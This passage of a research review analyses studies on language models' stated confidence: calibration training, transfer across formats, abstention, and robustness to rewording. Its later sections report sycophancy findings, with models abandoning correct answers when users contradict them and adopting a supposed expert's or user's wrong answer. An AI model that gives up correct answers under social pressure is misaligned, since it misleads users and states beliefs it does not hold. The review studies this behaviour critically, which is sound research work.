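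They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, so it is the closest of these signals to stated confidence. None of these results involve calibration training.

| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
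|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost entirely because of how it is defined. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so entropy can't rank them as more uncertain than right answers. The probe results are more informative, because the probes worked moderately well even on a dataset they hadn't been trained on. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about repeated errors that calibration training could teach a model to state. This counts against Yax and colleagues' suggestion that a model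 may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, which would make such errors undetectable from the model's internal states.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states, while that model processed the first model's answer, improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every case. The second model helps catch errors, but it doesn't provide evidence about the first model's uncertainty.

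### Teaching Gemma from its own samples

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers to a question were right. The study used 2,000 TriviaQA questions and a temperature of 0.7, and its registered plan included a stopping rule.

The registered version made stated confidence worse. The AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The cause was a filter meant to keep the model from learning wrong answers, which removed the 893 questions where the most common answer was wrong. Gemma got all ten samples right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%, with few in between. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions therefore had a target of 95%, and the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time.

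A second version, which the plan didn't include, kept all 2,000 questions. Its AUROC reached 0.774. The gain was 0.168 in the study's paired comparison, which is less than the difference between the two averages. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format.

The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers where it stated 5% and on 77% of those where it stated 95%. Stating 22% and 77% instead would have made it much better calibrated, even if it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the training also changed the answers. On MMLU, which was absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

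Despite its title, the study trains confidence to match estimated accuracy, not consistency. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its consistency is perfect, but its confidence target is 5%. Setting that target requires an answer key. So does the AUROC of 0.999 that the study reports for ten samples and uses as the benchmark for how much information the training recovered. Someone without the answers could measure only agreement, which would rank repeated errors at the top.

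A better comparison is with signals available for new questions. The trained model's stated confidence did better than the original model's first-token entropy, with an AUROC of 0.701, but worse than the best probe on the original model, which reached 0.837. This suggests the training left some usable information unstated, although the probe and the trained model were judged on different answers.

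The study doesn't report how the trained model's stated confidence relates to agreement among its own samples. It warns that the model may have learned the surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Testing the model on questions where its samples all agree, both in TriviaQA and in other subjects, would help settle this.

### Rewarding a match with consistency

Liu and colleagues do train stated confidence to match agreement among the model's responses. In their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), the model writes a response and gives each sentence a confidence from 0 to 1. For evaluation, they measure each sentence's consistency much as Liu and Cohan did, with 20 more responses and a second model as the judge. In training, the model already writes 32 responses to each question, so they use those as the samples.

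The main reward is for stated confidence that matches this consistency. Smaller parts of the reward cover correct answers, calibration against the truth and the right format. The new element is a further question, in which the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers compare this rating with the share of sentences that really were within 0.10 of their consistency:

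Z = 1 − (rated match − actual match)²

If a response matches its samples better than average for its group, the training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of four sentences are within 0.10, so the actual match is 0.75. If the model rates its match at 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. At a rating of 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75.

So even a poor self-rating receives most of the extra weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the main comparison, uses a multiplier of 1. An advantage of RLMF over this baseline could come from the accuracy of the self-ratings or just from giving more weight to responses that match well. A run with a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would distinguish between these explanations.

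Liu and colleagues score the result as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and consistency, and correct for how often each level of consistency occurs. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Model | Before training, hedges | Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | RLMF, numbers | RLMF, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

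The untrained models expressed their uncertainty in words, which a language model converted to numbers, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns for hedges. But a separate language model had rewritten the trained model's numbers as those hedges, so the large gain must be attributed to the whole system, including the rewriting model.

The score of 0.84 is probably less impressive than its distance from 0.5 suggests. The researchers describe 0.5 as the result for constant or random confidence, but that is true only of a model that always states 0% or 100%. On the original version of the score, which weights all levels of consistency from 0 to 1 equally, a model that always stated 50% would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75. The refined version may give a different figure. A plot for PopQA is stronger evidence because it shows that RLMF worked about equally well at every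 level of consistency, while a model that always stated 50% would do badly at the lowest and highest levels.

Most of RLMF's advantage for Qwen3-8B came from datasets other than PopQA, which supplied the 2,000 questions used for reinforcement learning. On PopQA, Qwen scored 0.75 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.85 after RLMF. On HaluEval, which tests whether models recognize made-up content, the scores were 0.20 and 0.82. Training on any of three other datasets instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81 for both models. These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence transfers well when it follows consistency.

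However, the models had already seen consistency values for questions from all ten test datasets before reinforcement learning. A supervised stage taught them the output format using 200 questions from each dataset (less a tenth held back for validation), with measured consistency as the confidence value in each example. A stricter test would leave some datasets out of both stages.

The answers also changed. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%. The study's Brier scores, which compare consistency rather than stated confidence with correctness, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. The internal signal therefore changed during training, and some of the closer match could have come from changes in the sampled answers rather than in the stated confidence. To find out how much, researchers could compare the trained model's stated confidence with the original model's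 consistency on the same questions and answers.

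## Does trained confidence carry over to other ways of asking?

In calibration training, the model usually states its confidence in one format, such as a number after the answer. If training connected an internal estimate to the model's output, calibration should improve in other formats too. A model that has learned to state 30% on questions it usually gets wrong should also be able to grade its answers to them a D, pick such a question as the harder of two, or decline to answer it. If training only taught the model which numbers to write after "Confidence:", calibration in the other formats should not change.

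Trained confidence may fail to carry over to a new format for reasons unrelated to confidence, which makes the failure weaker evidence. The format itself can be hard. For example, to compare two questions, a model has to assess both and ignore their order. Fine-tuning on one output format can also make a model worse at following other instructions. Researchers can train one copy of the model directly on the new format to see whether it can learn it. They can train another copy on the old format with shuffled confidence targets to measure how much harm the fine-tuning itself does.

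Successful transfer is evidence that the model hasn't just memorized a response pattern, but the model may still be relying on topic cues, because it can express confidence based on those cues equally well as a number, a word or a choice.

The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects the answer before calibration training. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence first, and for the answer separately, significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions. Each format therefore needs its own baseline score from the original model.

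### From grades and digits to percentages

Trained confidence transfers most easily to a new scale. Seo and colleagues trained models to rate their answers with letters from A to E and digits from 0 to 9, then tested two of them with percentages, decimals and the words "low", "medium" and "high". In Gemma-2-9B, ECE for percentages fell from 0.269 to 0.067 on TriviaQA, which supplied the training data, and from 0.255 to 0.089 on MMLU. Calibration also improved for words and decimals. Llama-3.1-8B showed similar gains, although its six starting scores for words are identical to Gemma's for percentages, which looks like a copying error.

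The paper doesn't report AUROC for the new scales, but the Brier scores allow a rough check of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Gemma's scores were between 0.154 and 0.176, better than the 0.203 that a constant confidence would give at the same accuracy. On MMLU they were between 0.184 and 0.192, against 0.197 for a constant, so most of the improvement there was in the overall level of confidence. The trained scales did little better on MMLU (0.186), so the new subject matter was a bigger problem than the new scale.

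### Rating one question and comparing two

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* tested a larger change of format. It trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks, separately and together. In one, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the other, it sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. In training, the correct choice was the question on which the model's ten sampled answers were more consistent.

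Both tasks used exam questions, grade-school maths and trivia. On new maths questions, single-question training cut GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. The table shows the same model's averages over three new domains (common misconceptions, medicine and law). The last two columns show how often the model chose the question with more consistent answers and, when it answered only one of the two correctly, how often it chose that one.

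| Training | AUROC, single question | ECE, single question | Chose the more consistent | Chose the one it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Single question | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Comparison | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Single-question training carried over to new domains, though less strongly and not to all of them. On the misconceptions, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The training did not carry over to comparisons. The rise from 0.61 to 0.64 in the last column is unreliable because the study's pooled estimate of that change is zero. Comparison training didn't improve single-question confidence either. The unchanged ECE is unsurprising, since comparisons couldn't have taught the model which numbers to use, but AUROC should have risen if the model had become better at judging which questions are harder.

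The study concludes that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal. However, the model states its confidence after answering in the single-question task, while in the comparison task it chooses before answering either question. This difference could also explain the result, because a model that has learned to judge a written answer may not have learned to predict its success from the question alone. Researchers could test this by having the model answer both questions before it compares them.

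GPT-4.1-mini did best on all four measures after joint training, but the joint model appears to have been trained on both sets of examples, so some of the gain may come from extra data. For Llama, joint training improved single-question confidence in new domains but was worse than comparison training alone for choosing the more consistent question (0.66 against 0.69). Training on several formats therefore doesn't reliably produce one shared estimate.

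A more direct check would compare the two formats. If a model states 80% on one question and 60% on another, it should choose the first when shown both. Researchers don't need an answer key to count how often its choices match its stated numbers. They should include only pairs with a clear difference in stated confidence, because noise could easily reverse the order of 71% and 70%.

### Before and after reasoning

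A model asked for its confidence at different points shouldn't always give the same number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so it is trained to estimate its overall chance of solving it, and the target is the share of right answers among several attempts. Afterwards it also has its reasoning and answer, so it is trained to estimate the chance that this particular answer is right, and the target is whether that single attempt was correct.

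If a model's early and late confidence are both optimal, the late confidence must equal the early confidence on average over many attempts at the same question. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, its early confidence should be 60%. After reasoning, it might state 90% on half of its attempts and 30% on the other half, which averages 60%. If its late confidence averaged 85% instead, at least one of the two would be wrong. Researchers can run this check without an answer key. A model that repeated its early confidence after reasoning would also pass, so they should also use labelled questions to check whether late confidence is higher on right attempts than on wrong attempts at the same question.

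In the 7-billion-parameter model, on datasets outside maths, confidence rose during reasoning by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong, so the confidence stated after reasoning does not just repeat the earlier one. But these averages combine different questions, so the changes may reflect a better estimate of each question's difficulty rather than an assessment of the particular answer.

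Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. In theory, this shouldn't change the best early number, because the correctness of single attempts averages out to the success rate. But it does change the best late number. If the success rate comes from eight attempts, the attempt being rated counts for only one-eighth of it, so the swap trains the model to give a late number that depends little on the answer. For example, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the model solves the question half the time, the best late confidence under the swapped target is 55%.

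On new datasets, the swapped version's late confidence had a higher ECE than CALIBER's in all six combinations of model and dataset. For the 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.256, compared with 0.111 for CALIBER. Part of that difference may come from the training schedule. The paper describes a first stage of 400 steps for the swapped version, while CALIBER's first stage was 400 steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one. On maths, which supplied the training data, the smaller model's ECE was slightly better with swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028), but its AUROC was lower.

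A 30-billion-parameter comparison model that stated confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 on maths but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score of 0.143 was about what it would have scored by giving the same confidence for every question. The questions may still have contained useful information. When Finlay and colleagues trained confidence before and after reasoning together from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a handful of values, because all attempts at a question share one target and their rewards barely differ. Training the early confidence alone first prevented the collapse.

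CALIBER trains confidence stated both before and after reasoning, so it doesn't test whether training one carries over to the other. RLCR trains models to state confidence only at the end. To test transfer, researchers could ask an RLCR-trained model for its confidence before it reasons and compare that number with the average of those it gives afterward.

### Swapping the answer

An answer-swap test changes only the answer that the model rates, not the question or the way of asking. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that states 90% confidence that a man was born in 1980 and also 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt.

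Seo and colleagues sampled up to 30 answers to each trivia question and removed duplicates. For each remaining answer, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible confidence rating. They then compared these distributions for every pair of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average and KL is the divergence defined earlier. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. Most values were close to zero in both models tested, and Seo and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

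That conclusion is too strong. Kim and Kang count two distributions as similar if the divergence is at most 0.1, which allows large differences. Suppose a model gives one answer the top rating 90% of the time and another answer the top rating 55% of the time, and otherwise gives the lowest rating. Average confidence in the two answers differs by 35 points, but the divergence is only 0.08. Their models also gave clearly unsuitable answers low confidence, so the independence holds at most among plausible answers. And if a model assigns two answers equal probability, it should give them the same confidence.

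A second test replaced the answer with meaningless padding. The untrained models still stated high confidence, which is harder to justify. After training with the researchers' method, ADVICE, their confidence shifted toward the lowest ratings.

ADVICE trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. It rewards the model for giving the two answers different confidence distributions, for having higher average confidence in the right one, and for averages that add up to 1. But Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly by default, and drew each wrong answer from its random samples, so the model already preferred the right answer in every pair. It could do well by stating high confidence in whichever answer it would normally give. That brings its stated confidence closer to an internal signal but doesn't help with errors it makes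 every time.

Models can also improve without training on pairs of answers. ConfTuner, which trains on one answer at a time, had a higher AUROC than ADVICE on TriviaQA for Gemma (0.827 against 0.774) and Mistral (0.803 against 0.747), though not for Llama. This makes Seo and colleagues' claim that ignoring the answer is the main cause of poor confidence estimates less likely.

### Changing who gave the answer

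Stated confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model for its confidence. On MMLU, six open-weight models stated more confidence in an answer when it was shown as their own, by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The effect on the seven-step scale ranged from 2.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B to 46 points in Qwen3-30B. In GPT-5.2, the effect was 11 points for percentages and 22 on the seven-step scale.

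The study calls this ownership bias, but on MMLU it tested all four options in turn, so at least three of the "own" answers to each question were ones the model would not have chosen. The MMLU result therefore measures the effect of telling the model an answer is its own more than the effect of the model having produced it. The percentage prompt also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the gap. In a version of MMLU without listed options, the gap was 16 points for percentages and 20 on the seven-step scale, so the effect isn't limited to multiple choice.

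The study recommends showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, which lowers confidence and usually improves calibration. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones better.

### Running both tests on a trained model

Researchers can combine the two tests by taking a common and a less common answer from the model's samples and showing each one twice, once as the model's answer and once as the user's. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in 70% of its samples and "Sydney" in 20%. The table gives invented confidence ratings before and after calibration training.

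| Answer | Share of samples | Before, as model's | Before, as user's | After, as model's | After, as user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 70% | 95% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Sydney | 20% | 90% | 75% | 30% | 25% |

Before training, changing the answer moves stated confidence by 5 points and changing the attribution moves it by 15. After training, changing the answer moves it by 45 points, close to the 50-point difference in sampling consistency, and changing the attribution moves it by 5. If training had only subtracted 30 points from every stated confidence, ECE might have improved just as much, but the two effects would still be 5 and 15 points.

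Every version should use the same wording, for instance "the answer" throughout. Reasoning is harder to handle because it usually argues for the model's original answer. If researchers change only the final answer, the model may state low confidence because the text contradicts itself. They can leave out the reasoning in every version or have the model write an argument for each answer, but either approach may produce text unlike anything in its training.

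Before the swap test, it also helps to supply the model's own answer and check that its confidence stays about the same as when it wrote the answer itself. Confidence did stay about the same in Kim and Kang's untrained models, but a calibration-trained model may have rated only answers it had just generated during training. If its confidence changes a lot, a poor result on the swap test may reflect the unfamiliar format. A model trained with ADVICE has already practised the swap, so the test is more informative for models trained another way.

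### Choosing to answer or defer

A choice between answering and deferring reveals confidence without asking for a number. In Kumaran's study, models rated their confidence without knowing that they would later choose whether to give their answer to a user or abstain. For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

The gap is positive when the signal predicts the model's choice better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in words and 0.20 for confidence stated in numbers, but 0.02 for token scores. In four reasoning models, confidence stated in words had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16.

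The gap can be positive even when nothing is wrong. The invented model from the start has learned to state 95% on its steady questions and 32.5% on the others, which gives it an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its AUROC for abstaining is 1. The gap is then 0.14, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and acts sensibly.

To address this problem, Kumaran also tested the part of verbalized confidence that token scores couldn't explain. That part predicted the later choice but not correctness, and in several settings it was slightly lower on right answers than on wrong ones. The result is consistent with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where stated confidence predicted abstaining independently of token scores in all four models tested.

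Probing the hidden states gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the choice is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. Steering gave stronger evidence, in an experiment where Kumaran took the activation direction associated with verbalized confidence and removed the part shared with token scores. Pushing the model toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often.

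In the Delegate Game, stated confidence and abstention may both depend on the model's readiness to commit to an answer. If they do, agreement between them is poor evidence that either reflects the chance of being right. Kumaran's models did abstain more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every setting, but sometimes by only 3 percentage points. Researchers should therefore compare a model's decisions to answer or abstain with correctness and an internal signal, as well as with its stated confidence.

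Whether a model answers or abstains also depends on how cautious it is. In the main prompt, Kumaran told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the models without reasoning. A neutral prompt lowered the rates but did not change the main pattern. To separate caution from confidence, researchers can rank the questions by the probability that the model gives to abstaining, which works even if the model almost always makes the same choice.

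Researchers can also vary the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A model that states 70% confidence should answer when L is 1, where the threshold is 50%, and abstain when L is 3, where it is 75%. The penalty at which the model switches to abstaining gives an implied confidence to compare with the stated one. Suppose calibration training lowers a model's stated confidence on hard questions from 95% to 40%, but it still answers them when L is 9, where the threshold is 90%. The change in stated confidence has then had little effect on its decisions, although the model may just be bad at weighing penalties. Asking it to make the same choice with the probability written in the prompt would show whether it can weigh them.

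## Does stated confidence hold up under rewording and pushback?

If rewording a question changes neither its meaning nor the model's answer, the model's stated confidence should barely change. The right response to pushback, however, depends on what the user says.

### Rewording the prompt

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures that need no answer key:

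- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, averaged over questions.
- Stability is the same calculation across sampled answers that share a meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between the most common answer and the least common one than among repeats of the most common one.

If a model states 80% confidence whenever it answers "Canberra" and 50% whenever it answers "Sydney", its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.3. Sensitivity doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence, so it would also be 0.3 if the two percentages were swapped.

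The researchers tested ten confidence scores on 11 off-the-shelf models and four sets of factual questions. The table shows six of the scores on SciQ, averaged over the models.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Token score | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Token score, rescaled | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
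| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Good calibration rarely went with poor stability. On SciQ and PopQA, none of the ten scores fell below 0.89 on robustness or stability. The common failure was low sensitivity. For example, the probe that reads the end of the question was well calibrated on both datasets, but it gave every answer to a question the same confidence because it doesn't see the answer.

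Stated confidence hardly changed when the prompt changed, or even when the answer did. A model that always states 95% would score a perfect 1 on both robustness and stability, so high scores are weak evidence that a model is reporting its own uncertainty.

Calibration can also raise robustness and stability without making confidence more informative. Rescaling the token score left its AUROC at 0.68 but raised both measures and lowered sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Shrinking the spread of the scores by a factor of about four would produce all three changes. Calibration training that pulls stated confidence toward the average would have the same effect. Researchers should therefore compare the variation across wordings with the variation across questions. A standard deviation of 2 points across wordings gives a robustness of 0.98, but that variation is large if stated confidence varies by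 only 4 points between questions.

Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared only prompts that led to equivalent answers. They also left out sampling consistency, because their measures already depend on repeated samples. Their results therefore don't show whether stated confidence and consistency change together when someone rewords the question itself. For example, a paraphrase could lower the share of samples answering "Canberra" from 90% to 60% while the model states 85% confidence both times. The stated confidence would be robust to the rewording but wouldn't reflect the change in the model's answers.

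### What should pushback change?

A user can push back in at least four ways. They can express doubt without making a claim ("Are you sure?"), contradict the answer without giving a reason ("You are wrong!"), or name an alternative ("I think it's Sydney"). They can also supply evidence, such as a passage from a reliable source, which is the only one of the four that clearly warrants a change in the model's confidence.

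The other kinds may still justify a small one, because users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of this objection if the answer is right) / (chance if it is wrong)

If users object to 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an objection halves the odds that the answer is right. Confidence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should then fall to 67%, or 2 to 1. If a script objects to every answer in an experiment, the objection carries no information and confidence should stay the same, but the model has no access to that fact. A modest drop after an objection therefore doesn't indicate a fault, and a test for residual disagreement should check whether the stated number and the internal signal drop together.

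The test also needs some messages that contain evidence, because a model that never changed its response would pass a test of pressure alone. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes giving in to pressure when the evidence stays the same from failing to respond when the evidence changes, and trains against each separately.

### Measuring the signals before and after a challenge

Researchers can record the model's answer, its stated confidence, its token score and about 20 sampled answers. They then add the user's objection to the conversation and repeat the measurements.

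Researchers need to measure a model's confidence in its original answer both before and after a challenge, because the model may change its answer. If it switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" and states 80% both times, its confidence in "Canberra" has fallen to 20% at most, although the stated number is the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both times how likely "Canberra" is to be right.

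They also need a control conversation in which the user just asks the model to answer again. An extra turn can shift the signals by itself, particularly the token score, which depends heavily on the preceding text. The effect of the objection is the change after it minus the change after the neutral request.

The table shows four invented results for one question, after allowing for the control.

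| Stated confidence | Agreement with the original answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 95% to 55% | The stated number follows the answers |
| 90% to 50% | 95% to 93% | The stated number responds to the objection, but the answers don't |
| 90% to 88% | 95% to 40% | The answers change and the stated number misses it |
| 90% to 88% | 95% to 93% | Neither responds, which is right for bare doubt and wrong for strong evidence |

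When both signals fall, the model may be too easily swayed, but the user can still tell from its stated confidence that the answer has become unstable. If only the stated number falls, the model is expressing more doubt even though its answers are no less stable. In that case, calibration training may have taught it to sound less sure whenever someone objects.

When stated confidence and sampled answers shift together after pushback, the model hasn't necessarily reconsidered. Its new samples may repeat the user's claim even if it would rate that claim as false when asked directly. Adding P(True) or a probe can reveal this.

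Researchers should compare changes in stated confidence and agreement question by question. Suppose stated confidence falls by 20 points on every question, while agreement falls by 40 points on half of them and stays the same on the rest. Both fall by 20 points on average, but a user can't tell from the stated confidence which answers lost agreement.

How firmly the model held an answer matters too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate it from the influence of the user's claim:

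gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the starting gap in log probability between the two answers. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, the gap is 4.58, so a push of 2.5 doesn't change the answer. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, the gap is 2.08, and the same push does change it. Calibration training could make token probabilities less extreme in this way. The trained model would then change its answers more often, even though the user's claims influenced it no more than before. Researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing answers with similar starting gaps.

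### Doubt and contradiction

Models react differently to doubt and contradiction, and contradiction doesn't always have the stronger effect. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They tried three separate follow-ups to each answer: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for confidence from 1 to 100. The table shows how many right answers each model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

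| Model | Right at first | Doubt: lost | Doubt: corrected | Contradiction: lost | Contradiction: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude lost 71% of its right answers after a message contradicting it but only 7% after one expressing doubt. GPT-5.2 lost 23% after the contradiction and 54% after the doubt, so the models' ranking depends on which message a study uses. Saadat and Nemzer tested only one wording of each message, so some of the contrast may come from the wording.

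The study's confidence score adds the stated number for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating x scores x(2p − 1) on average, so the best strategy is to state 100 whenever p is above one half. The study reads Gemini's total of 13,795, the highest of any model, as good calibration, but Gemini would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Claude scored 7,876, while stating the same number every time would have scored at most 6,200. Claude's stated confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but Claude still gave up most of its right answers when contradicted.

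The experiment doesn't measure stated confidence after a challenge, so it can't show whether confidence fell when a model changed its answer. But because all three follow-ups start from the same initial answer, the data could show whether a model is more likely to abandon answers it gave with less confidence.

Yao and colleagues addressed a similar question, using token scores to measure how firmly a model held an answer before the user challenged it. They tested 13 versions of five open model lineages, from base models to released assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers held equally firmly. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained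 models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

By contrast, when a claim appeared in the original prompt, even base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so they already took some account of how informative the claim was likely to be. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a supposed expert's wrong answer to the question and found that GPT-4 adopted it 80% of the time. The probability of the right option fell by 0.51 on average, and that of the expert's option rose by 0.69. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer only 4% of the time. Neither study recorded stated confidence.

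### Separating the user's stance from the answer supplied

A user who replies "You're wrong, it's Sydney" is both disagreeing and supplying an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, varied the two separately. After a model answered a short factual question, the user asked again, agreed, or disagreed, and either gave no answer or supplied a right or wrong one. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions, with 119 right and 81 wrong first answers.

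| User's message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 |
| Contradiction alone | 12 | 71 |
| Right answer alone | 57 | 10 |
| Contradiction with the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer alone | 1 | 77 |
| Contradiction with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the model responds to the supplied answer rather than the stance. That holds for corrections, but a contradiction alone still caused the model to lose 60% of its right answers. It made the answers unstable without guiding the model toward correct ones.

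The model also followed right and wrong suggestions at similar rates. Suggesting only the right answer corrected 70% of errors, and suggesting only a wrong answer overturned 65% of right answers. If the model had used its own knowledge to judge the suggestions, those rates should have been further apart.

The advantage of supplying an answer also appeared in other open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran retained, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. The advantage held across 27 paraphrases of the messages, where the correction rate averaged 2.6% without an answer and 27.5% with the right one.

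Tran then tested real evidence on errors that remained after the models were asked to answer again. The user supplied one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. In four models, the best-ranked sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best-ranked sentence without it corrected only 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. The models may therefore have been taking an answer from the text more than judging how well the text supported it. Testing sentences that mention a wrong answer without supporting it would help to distinguish the two.

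### Four signals in one conversation

Tran also measured stated confidence, a token score, a probe's output and P(True) before and after the user's message. Tran fitted the probe to the first answers and then left it unchanged. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

| User's message | Stated confidence | Token score | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
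| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Contradiction with the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The signals moved in different directions after every message, and Tran concludes that they can't all be estimates of one underlying belief. But much of the movement also appears when the user only asks again. After subtracting that movement, a contradiction with a wrong answer lowers all four signals, though by very different amounts (0.07, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.27, in the order of the table).

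Stated confidence failed most clearly after the user supplied the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but stated confidence fell by 15 points. It was also 5 points lower than after the neutral request, when it should have been higher.

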